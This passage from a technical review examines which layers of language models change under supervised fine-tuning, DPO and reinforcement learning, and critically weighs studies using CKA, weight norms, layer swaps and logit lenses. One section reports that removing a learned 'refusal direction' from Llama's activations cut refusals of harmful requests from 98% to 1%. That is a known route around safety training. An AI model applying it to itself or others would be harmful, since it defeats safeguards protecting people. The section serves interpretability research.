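where $b_{ij}$ is the entry for texts $i$ and $j$ in the base model's centred matrix, and $s_{ij}$ is the same entry for the fine-tuned model. CKA is 1 when both versions have the same pattern of similarities. It stays at 1 if fine-tuning only rotates all the vectors together or lengthens them by the same factor.

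In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Most of the change is therefore in the last eighth of the model, but even there the two versions arrange the texts in much the same way. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the biggest changes in four models were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. CKA there, calculated from individual tokens, was about 0.7 to 0.9, which indicates a larger change than in OLMo2-32B.

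CKA can't detect a shift that is the same for every text, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance between the two versions' average vectors. This distance was below 1 in most layers and rose to over 12 in the last five. These figures appear to come from a 40-layer model, although the paper's surrounding text discusses OLMo2-32B. The distance is hard to interpret because activations also became much larger in the last fifth of the layers, and the same relative change produces a greater distance between longer vectors. But cosine similarity, which ignores length, also fell near the end, so longer vectors can't fully explain the increase.

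The last fifth of the layers was already unusual before fine-tuning. In both versions, the activations there grew in size and varied along fewer directions than in the middle layers. Pretraining must have produced most of this pattern, and it may partly determine where fine-tuning has visible effects. Consistent with this, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) used CKA to compare a model's layers with one another and found that the layers where the score changes abruptly are also the most easily modified during fine-tuning.

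Zhao and colleagues chose these models to study SFT without reinforcement learning or other later training. However, one of their tables lists OLMo-2-Instruct as trained by SFT alone, but the Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, also used preference training and reinforcement learning. If Zhao and colleagues used that version instead of the separate SFT one, some of the differences come from the later training.

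### Differences accumulate along the residual stream

Activations can diverge with depth even if fine-tuning changes every layer equally. Let $d_\ell$ be the difference between what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream after fine-tuning and what it added before. If the input vectors are the same, the total difference after $L$ layers is

$$h'_L - h_L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell$$

Suppose every $d_\ell$ has length 1 and the directions are independent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent directions are almost perpendicular, so the squared lengths add up and the distance after $L$ layers is about $\sqrt{L}$. The two versions are 1 apart after the first layer, about 4 apart after 16 layers and about 8 apart after 64. If all the shifts pointed the same way, the distance after 64 layers would be 64. In both cases the difference is greatest at the last layer, even though that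 layer contributed no more than the others.

A layer can also contribute to the difference even if its own weights don't change, because it receives different vectors from the layers below and so usually produces a different output.

This accumulation explains why distances grow, but not why the change is concentrated at the end. With independent shifts, the distance increases only from 7.5 at layer 56 to 8 at layer 64. If the layers' original outputs are also independent and equally long, the residual-stream vector grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$ too, so the difference stays the same relative to the vector's length. A sharp late fall in cosine similarity or CKA therefore needs another cause, such as larger weight changes in the last layers, shifts that point in similar directions, or late layers that amplify differences from earlier ones.

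The comparisons above run each model from its first layer, so any difference at a later layer combines that layer's own change with the effects of changes in earlier layers. One way to isolate the layer's own change would be to give its pretrained and fine-tuned versions the same input and compare their outputs.

### Similar vectors can contain different features

A layer's vectors can change in ways that matter even when their cosine similarity is high. Suppose a vector changes from (100, 3, 0) to (100, 0, 3), where the second and third numbers stand for two different features of the text. The cosine similarity is 0.999, even though one feature has replaced the other, because the first number is much larger than the others and did not change.

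Chopra (2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*) looked for such changes with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a combination of features from a long list, most of them inactive for any one token. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared three of its 26 layers before and after. Each cell below gives the before-and-after cosine similarity of the model's own vectors, then that of the autoencoder's features.

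| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The features changed much more than the vectors did, and layer 22 changed most on every task. This supports the view that activations differ most near the output, though Chopra did not measure the last three layers. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show the effect of additional SFT. The autoencoder may account for part of the measured change in features, because its developers trained it on the model's original activations and it may describe the new ones less accurately. Like the vectors, the features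 at layer 22 also reflect changes in earlier layers.

Chopra concludes that safety training is an exception that mostly disrupts features in earlier layers. Chopra counted 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while the other tasks had at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. But ten features were recorded for each direction of change that stood out from the rest, so the counts only show that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The table shows the opposite pattern, since safety training left the features at layer 22 less similar than those at layer 7.

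### Next-token accuracy by layer

Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 0.05 for the first 50 layers. On text from MMLU, it then rose to 0.60 before falling to 0.52 at the last layer. They interpret the late rise as the point where the model adapts to the task and leave the final fall for later study.

The rise may have little to do with fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that intermediate layers in newer models tend to stay unlike the last layer until near the end, so a base model would probably show much the same rise.

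An eight-point fall at the last layer is more surprising, given the earlier evidence that next-token prediction improves all the way to the output. The fall may be real, or the code may have normalised the last vector twice. Even if it is real, it is a fall in how well the model predicts tokens in text, not in how well it answers exam questions. Attributing it to SFT would also require showing that the fall is smaller in the base model, and Zhao and colleagues don't make that comparison.

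### Weights change more in later layers

To measure weight changes, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and calculated

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \{W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O\}} \lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\rVert_F^2}$$

for each layer. The Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer.

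This formula covers only the four attention matrices and leaves out the feed-forward networks, which contain most of a layer's weights in these models, so the total change could follow a different pattern. The formula also measures absolute change. If the last layer's weights started out twice as large as an early layer's, a change of 0.10 in the last layer would be proportionally equal to a change of 0.05 in the early one.

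Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the layers. This may be part of the explanation, but common optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so a uniformly weaker signal would not by itself make early weights change less. Later weights might instead change more because their signals are more consistent, so that successive steps add up rather than cancel.

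They also found that layers with larger weight changes had lower cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned versions, with a correlation of −0.79 in OLMo2-13B. But weight change rises with depth and similarity falls, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

In a much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) also found that weights change more in layers nearer the output. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing 1,070 models. The pattern is therefore probably common in SFT, at least for models of this size.

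### The size of a change and its effect on scores

Harada and colleagues also correlated the amount of weight change at each depth with the average improvement across their benchmarks. The correlation was highest about 60% of the way through the models and lower near the output, even though the weights changed more there.

So the size of the late changes is a poor predictor of how much a model improves, but the changes could still be necessary. If every fine-tuned model needed the same adjustment in its last layer, for example to start its reply in the right format, the size of that adjustment would hardly vary and could not correlate with the improvement. Late changes might also vary for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the length or style of the training answers, which would weaken the correlation.

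From the same depth onwards, the fine-tuned models' activations also had a higher intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that it takes more numbers to describe how they vary. Harada and colleagues take this as a sign that changes in the middle layers expand the range of representations. The difference persisted to the output, which is consistent with later layers inheriting it.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested causation more directly by resetting some fine-tuned weights to their pretrained values. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer factual questions without reference material. In models trained on 1,920 questions, resetting the 20% of weights that had changed most raised accuracy by 1.2 to 9.9 points, depending on the training set. They conclude that most of the updates are unnecessary for improving the model's knowledge.

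That conclusion depends on how they ranked the changes. They divided each change by the weight's original value, which gives changes to tiny weights a high rank. Going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 is a relative change of 100%, while going from 0.1 to 0.11 is only 10%, although the absolute change is 100 times larger. The updates they could safely remove may therefore have been mostly small. These updates were also spread almost evenly over the 32 layers, with 3.8% in the first and 2.8% in the last, so there is no sign that the late layers contain most of the unnecessary changes.

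In *DiaBlo*, Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, then kept the changes to a random one in 64 weights, rescaled them and discarded the rest. The model still solved 64.1% of the problems, which is another sign that much of the total change is dispensable. The average weight change across a layer is therefore a poor measure of how much that layer contributes to the score.

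### Swapping layers and training one group at a time

Zhao and colleagues swapped groups of layers between base and fine-tuned models to find out which groups affect performance. In OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They describe this as an inverted U, but on 1,000 questions these changes would amount to one to three answers. The lack of any large effect on MMLU is more informative than the shape.

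They then added LoRA corrections to selected fifths of the layers, keeping the total number of trainable weights roughly constant. The table gives the GSM8K percentage scores reported in the paper's text.

| Model | All layers | Best selection | First fifth only | Last fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19 | – | – | 13.5 |
| OLMo2-7B | 28 | 37.5 (second fifth) | – | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27 | 30 (second to fourth fifths) | 22 | – |
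| OLMo2-32B | 29 | 32 (second and third fifths) | 25 | – |

The 9.5-point gain in OLMo2-7B came from training the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input. Zhao and colleagues call this the upper-middle segment, but by their notation it lies below the centre of the model.

They argue that the middle layers do better because they combine new information with what the model already knows, whereas the last layers overwrite existing features. To support this, they measured the perplexity of OLMo2-13B on prompts from two instruction-following tests. On one test, perplexity rose from 14.53 before tuning to 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.65 after training the last fifth and 14.70 after training all layers. Training the middle layers disturbed the model's predictions least, but even the largest increase was only about 1%, which is weak evidence of forgetting, and a smaller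 change can also mean that the model learned less.

The setup of the comparison could explain part of the advantage. Because the total number of trainable weights is fixed, training only one fifth of the layers gives each of them about five times as many trainable weights as training all the layers would, so the corrections can be more complex. Five segments also allow 31 selections, and choosing the best one by its test score favours lucky results. Luck would be unlikely to explain a 9.5-point gain on GSM8K's full test of 1,319 problems, but the three-point gains in the two larger models would be only about 1.7 standard errors, even before accounting for the choice of the best selection.

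Tuning all layers also gives nearly the same score for the models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models normally do much better on school mathematics, so the training settings or the scoring may have lowered the scores. The advantage of training only the middle layers might then be specific to those settings.

Dividing the model more finely produced a less symmetrical pattern. When Zhao and colleagues trained one tenth of OLMo2-13B at a time on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first tenth to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. They consider the range from 20% to 80% of the way through the model a good region to train. But training the eighth tenth, which lies inside that range, gave only 42.2%, less than training the first. If they scored the test as yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, chance was 50%, and all ten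 results were below it.

Gurses and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different form of fine-tuning. Their method divides each weight matrix into a grid of blocks and trains only the blocks on the diagonal. With 64 blocks along each side, it trains one weight in 64. They applied it to Llama 3 8B, a base model, training only eight neighbouring layers at a time. The result for all layers comes from a separate experiment on the same model and test.

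| Layers trained | 0–7 | 8–15 | 16–23 | 24–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.67 | 58.92 | 40.47 | 31.63 | 67.68 |

Changing the last eight layers produced about half the accuracy of changing the first eight. The layers in this model are all the same size, so a difference in the number of trained weights can't explain the gap. This result is the clearest evidence against the idea that SFT's gains come mainly from changes to the last layers.

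Early layers have an advantage in such a test because changing them can affect every later layer. Training only layers 24 to 31 can alter how the model uses the results of the first 24 layers, but not how those layers calculate them. Mathematics probably requires changes to those calculations more than adopting a polite tone does, so late layers might do better if the goal were a new style.

### Resetting one group at a time

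Ye and colleagues also reset all the weights in four neighbouring layers to their pretrained values and left the other layers fine-tuned. They did this for five training sets, grouped by how often the pretrained model could already complete the facts correctly. The resulting scores closely match those of their models trained on 240 questions, so the table uses those models for comparison, with accuracy in per cent.

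| Facts the model already completed correctly | Nothing reset | Layers 0–3 reset | Lowest score with four of layers 4–27 reset | Layers 28–31 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 9.8 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 21.6 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 53.8 | 56.5 | 34.7 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 2.8 | 59.1 | 50.8 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 47.3 |

Resetting the first four layers lowered the score most in four of the five cases. In the fifth, resetting the last four lowered it much more, by almost 25 points. Resetting any four layers in between never lowered it by more than three points.

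These results count against both the view that fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers and the view that it mainly changes the middle layers. But the score of 3% after resetting the first four layers doesn't prove that those layers contain nearly everything the model learned. The later layers had adapted to the fine-tuned early layers and may work badly with the old ones, so the reset might break the model instead of returning it to its earlier ability. The pretrained model's score in the same question format would help distinguish these two possibilities.

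### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. The last layers can have the largest changes in weights and activations while changes to earlier layers do more for accuracy. Zhao et al. and Harada et al. each found both patterns.

Training one group of layers also tests whether changes in that group are enough to produce a gain, while resetting one group tests whether the fine-tuned model needs those changes. Suppose six groups of middle layers each learn a similar correction, and any one of them would be enough. Training a single group would then work well, and resetting a single group would do no harm. That could explain why training middle layers gives good results but resetting them has little effect. Ye and colleagues could test this by resetting layers 4 to 27 together.

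Method doesn't fully explain the disagreement about the first layers. On GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues got poor results from training the first fifth, while Gurses and colleagues got their best result from training the first quarter. In a 32-layer model, the first quarter includes a layer or two from the second fifth, where Zhao and colleagues had their largest gain, but this small overlap seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The studies also used different models and types of fine-tuning, and neither varied one while keeping the other fixed.

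The studies also disagree about whether training only some layers beats training all of them. When Gurses and colleagues trained all layers, they trained four times as many weights as when they trained a selection. But in another of their tests, on common-sense questions with a smaller Llama model, cutting the number of trainable weights to a quarter lowered the score by only half a point. So the seven-point advantage of training all layers probably comes more from where the trained weights are than from how many there are.

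It is also unclear why resetting the last four layers was so harmful after training on one of Ye and colleagues' datasets but harmless after training on two others. The model, number of training questions and test were the same. The datasets differed in how well the model already knew the facts, but the damage did not rise or fall steadily with that knowledge.

These results mean that the layer where accuracy drops may not be the layer that caused the drop. If lens accuracy fell more steeply after SFT, the fine-tuned early layers might be passing different vectors to the late ones. Putting the base model's last layers into the fine-tuned model would help show whether the early or late layers caused the steeper drop. The exchange in OLMo2-13B comes close to this test, and exchanging the last fifth of the layers changed MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's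 experiments, LoRA also usually left the decision layer in place.

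## Do RLHF and reinforcement learning mainly change the last layers?

Reinforcement learning and preference training change weights throughout a model, and the most direct measurements show that these changes are not concentrated near the output. Post-trained models give more confident answers, and that confidence appears in the last layers when viewed with a logit lens. Published comparisons don't show whether post-training removes the late drop in accuracy.

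### Separating the stages

Comparing a base model with the same developer's instruct version usually doesn't show which training stage caused a difference, because most instruct versions combine SFT, preference training and sometimes reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Much of the evidence about RLHF also concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of responses, without a separate model of people's ratings. It raises the probability of the response people preferred relative to the other.

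Some public models help separate the effects of the training stages. Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1, has public checkpoints (copies of the weights) from after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Other developers, including DeepSeek with R1-Zero, have applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT first.

### Which weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared such checkpoints weight by weight in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, and they classed DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning. GRPO, in the table below, generates several responses to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

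| Before | After | Method | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | Tülu 3 8B, DPO | DPO | 81.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | Tülu 3 70B, DPO | DPO | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, instruct | DeepSeekMath 7B, RL | GRPO | 68.5 |

SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, one trained with DPO and one with a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME. In both, nearly all layers had a similar share of changed weights, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed.

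This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning changes only the last few layers. It doesn't rule out larger changes near the output, since the weights there could change by larger amounts even if the share of weights that change is the same as in other layers.

Rounding may also exaggerate how many weights stay the same. The checkpoints use bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a shift of 0.00005 can vanish when the developer saves the model. But such small shifts seem to matter little. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with the unchanged weights frozen, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training, and average test scores were slightly higher.

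Like reinforcement learning, SFT on the model's own responses, filtered for quality, changed few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute the sparse pattern mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports the opposite for versions of Qwen3-14B, where about 98% of weights changed under both SFT and reinforcement learning. The two studies may differ in their starting models or in how they define a change. In the Qwen study, the largest change to any single weight in the unembedding matrix was slightly bigger after reinforcement learning than after one form of SFT, which the paper interprets as reinforcement learning reshaping the output layer. But one weight among hundreds of millions is very weak evidence about the matrix as a whole.

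Gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, also suggest an even spread across layers. In *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026), the 30% of layers with the strongest signal under GRPO carried 35.7% of the total, close to the 30% expected from a perfectly even spread. For SFT, the paper cites an earlier study in which the top 30% carried more than 80%. The two figures come from different experiments, so the training method may not explain all of the difference. But *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that the layers that changed most depended on the model and the task.

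In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined 12 series of checkpoints. They divided the change in each weight matrix into a part that strengthens or weakens the matrix's existing connections between inputs and outputs, and a part that makes new connections. In 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved maths scores, removing the first part left the score within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. Post-training therefore does more than strengthen or weaken what each layer already did. The test altered all layers together, so it doesn't show which layers contain the useful changes.

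Qi and colleagues also found that the new connections made by reinforcement learning were nearly perpendicular to those made by the earlier SFT. Independent changes would usually be nearly perpendicular too, so this mainly means that reinforcement learning doesn't continue in the same direction as SFT.

Small weight changes can accompany large differences in activations. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), DPO changed the weights much less than SFT did, yet CKA in the late layers was only about 0.45. As with SFT, accumulated differences from earlier layers could explain the low CKA.

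### Knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

Some studies look for changes in how a model's layers behave instead of changes in its weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The Llama SFT model comes from the Tülu 3 project, while Meta trained the instruct model separately, so a difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

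To find where the models use stored facts, the researchers took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked whether each was true. They copied one vector at a time from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one and measured

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

A high value means that the vector at that layer and token carries information that helps decide the answer. For Llama, the maps of these values had a correlation of about 0.98 or more between the base model and each later version on all seven sets of statements.

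The maps are less sensitive than that figure suggests. The researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small changes. Agreement is also automatic at one point in the map, because copying the last layer's vector at the last token copies the answer in any model. The same location can also hold different content before and after post-training. Vectors from the base model almost always worked when copied into the post-trained versions, but vectors from the post-trained versions often failed in the base model, so post-training had added representations that the base model couldn't use.

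The direction that separates true from false statements inside the models changed little. The researchers computed it at a single layer by subtracting the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the instruct model's vectors about as well as a probe built from the instruct model itself. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate and the instruct model's was 94.7% accurate. Across six sets of statements and both later versions of Llama, using the base model's probe never lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 points.

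Refusal changed more. The researchers computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the model's vectors to suppress refusals, or added it to produce them. The table gives results for Llama on 100 requests of each type.

| Model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removal (%) | Harmless requests refused after addition (%) |
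|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No intervention | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | SFT | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | SFT | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |

The researchers conclude that the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly. The results clearly support this for the instruct model, but adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so some of the base model's refusal mechanism still worked after SFT. The researchers removed the direction at every layer, so the experiment can't show whether the change was in the late layers.

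Their comparison of entropy neurons did concern the last layer. Post-training left these neurons largely unchanged, so the researchers concluded that they don't explain the change in confidence. However, a neuron with unchanged weights can become more or less active if its input from earlier layers changes. Measuring the neurons' activity on the same prompts before and after post-training would test this.

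### Zeroing one layer at a time

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, asked whether post-training changes which layers a model depends on. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- the base model;
- an instruct model;
- a distilled model, which learned from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written;
- a model that other researchers had trained from the base version by reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

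The last of these isolates reinforcement learning from SFT, though not the kind that uses human feedback.

Nepal and colleagues tested the model with each layer removed in turn, setting all the layer's attention and feed-forward weights to zero so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. On GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%, far more than removing any of the others. The same layers were critical in all four versions. On TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions, the largest reductions were only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out.

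Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 23 is in the last fifth of the model. It is essential for mathematics and does not spoil answers. Llama's critical layers are just past the middle, although Nepal and colleagues also noticed some sensitivity in its final layers.

In one of their sample answers, the Qwen base model without layer 23 had to work out how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute. It set up the right division but answered 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also reasoned in the right order but got a division wrong. If these examples are typical, the critical layers may support calculation more than reasoning in general.

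Zeroing a layer is an imprecise test, since some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar vectors. Removing one layer at a time also misses cases where two layers can do the same job, which might be why TriviaQA has no critical layer. Small errors can also compound more in a maths solution than in a trivia answer. The prompts differed between versions, though that makes the agreement between the versions more impressive.

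A layer's weights can change during reinforcement learning even if the layer stays equally important. Suppose a base model solves 50% of problems, but only 10% with layer 23 removed, while its reinforcement-learning version solves 80%, but only 15% with that layer removed. Layer 23 is critical in both models, but the 30-point improvement could come from new weights in layer 23, in the last layer or across all the layers. Deleting layer 23 can't show how much of the gain depends on changes to that layer, but replacing it with the base model's layer 23 would.

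### A small experiment on preferences

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, makes the most specific claim about where preference training has its effect. He compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of responses, each with one that people had preferred. For each pair, he measured

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{preferred}) - \log P(\text{rejected})$$

and copied activations from the instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time. The difference increased most when he copied the middle layers, especially around layer 8 of the 16, and the early and late layers had little effect.

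This result deserves little weight. Chaudhury describes the instruct model as a product of SFT in one place and of DPO in another, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The supporting regression selected only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so such a regression may pick one of them almost arbitrarily.

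The small effect in the late layers is puzzling too. If Chaudhury replaced the whole residual stream after the last layer, the base model should have given nearly the same output as the instruct model, because only the final normalisation and unembedding remained. The effect at that layer should then equal the full difference between the two models. If that effect was small, the instruct model favoured the preferred responses only slightly more than the base model did, and the larger effect in the middle layers may come from mixing the two models' activations.

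### More confident answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report that post-training makes models much more confident in their mistakes. They asked five pairs of base and instruct models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95:

$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} \ge 0.95$$

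Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruct models as in the base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they rose from 38 to 596. The chat format explains part of the increase, since with a plain question-and-answer prompt the instruct models made only 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the plain prompt had none, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change in weights either.

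Confidence grew from stage to stage in the Tülu 3 checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of questions answered confidently, the entropy of the first answer token, and the margin between the two highest logits for that token.

| Stage | Confident and right (%) | Confident and wrong (%) | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| After SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 2.818 | 1.465 |
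| After DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62 | 3.83 | 1.936 | 2.024 |

Confidence increased at every stage, and SFT accounted for nearly half of the fall in entropy. Correct answers became more confident too, but confident errors grew faster, from 4% of confident answers in the base model to 13% in the final one.

Huang and colleagues also studied a series based on Mistral-7B, but those results are harder to interpret because the DPO version wrote answers of about 30 to 40 tokens. Its first token was probably often a word like "The", and high confidence in that word doesn't indicate confidence in the answer.

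### Where the confidence appears

Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B and found that the margin stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then rose above 4 in the last layers. They conclude that overconfidence emerges only after about 85% of the model's depth.

The way they chose the answers guarantees part of this result. They analysed only answers that ended with high confidence. A token with a probability of 0.95 must lead every other token by at least

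$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

so the margin had to become large somewhere. The base model's few confident errors showed the same late rise. Post-training made such answers far more common, but it didn't create the late pattern.

Post-training also did not make the final answer emerge at an earlier layer. For confident errors in Mistral-7B, the output token became the top prediction and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average in the instruct model and 27.9 in the base model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the averages were 35.3 for the instruct model and 32.1 for the base model.

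Post-training may also change layers well before the last ones. At layer 16 of 32, entropy was 2.72 standard deviations lower in the instruct model than in the base model. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' statement that entropy stays high in all the groups until the late layers. If the layer-16 figure is right, post-training changed the middle of the model too, and the late layers may be amplifying a difference that comes from earlier layers.

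Huang and colleagues explain the growing margins by the loss that DPO minimises. Let $\Delta r$ be how much the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one since DPO began. For one pair of responses,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta r} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta r)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The derivative never reaches zero, so training always pushes $\Delta r$ higher. The push soon becomes weak, though. When $\beta\,\Delta r$ is 5, it is less than 1.4% of its initial strength. And $\Delta r$ compares whole responses, so it can grow without a larger margin between the top two tokens. The formula also doesn't say which layers will change.

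Huang and colleagues provide better evidence from a training experiment. They trained a Mistral-7B instruct model with DPO for ten passes over the same data. Its average margin rose from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the last, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. With a version of DPO that caps $\Delta r$, the margin ended at 3.77 and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. Prolonged preference training can therefore lower final accuracy, but ten passes is an extreme test, and accuracy had not dropped after one.

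Information loss in the last layers doesn't seem to cause the fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish confident correct answers from confident errors. In a model trained with ten passes of ordinary DPO, the probes' AUC rose from 0.735 at layer 8 to 0.804 at layer 31, the highest of the four layers tested. In the base model, it rose from 0.739 to 0.809.

### Does post-training remove the late drop?

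Higher confidence alone neither causes nor removes an accuracy drop in the final layers. To find out whether post-training removes the drop, one would compare accuracy at each layer before and after each stage of post-training.

The evidence covers only parts of this comparison. The late drop under misleading prompts also appeared in the instruction-tuned models that Halawi and colleagues tested, so post-training doesn't always remove it. The base and instruct models that Miyashita tested differed too little to show an effect.

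Huang and colleagues argue that the correct token is "suppressed" when a model makes a confident error. In Mistral-7B, the correct token's median rank was 42 for PopQA questions and 6 for the better-known facts in TriviaQA. But a low rank doesn't show suppression unless the token ranked higher at an earlier layer. In the first 80% of the layers, the lens's top token matched the model's final top token less than a quarter of the time, even for correct answers, so an answer had rarely emerged in these layers. Huang and colleagues also cite their probes as evidence that the model has no hidden correct answer, but those probes can only detect that an answer is wrong, not identify the right one.

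Huang and colleagues tried DoLa as a remedy for confident errors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It removed only 8.3% of them, from 324 to 297, while keeping 97.1% of the correct answers. This provides little evidence about overrides, because DoLa isn't designed to restore answers that the late layers have pushed down. They also used a simplified version that subtracts a fifth of an earlier layer's logits from the final ones. The cutoff in standard DoLa would prevent any change to a token with a probability of 0.95.

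It is unclear from their results even whether post-training raises or lowers final accuracy. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy over all the questions falls from 52.3% in the base model to 41.6% in the instruct model. In another, it rises on both question sets, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The same contradiction appears for the other three model pairs in both tables.

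The four Tülu 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions in the same plain format, choose its best layer using separate questions, and compare the drop in accuracy from that layer to the last one across training stages. If the drop shrank between two checkpoints, swapping their last layers would help show whether changes in those layers were the cause.
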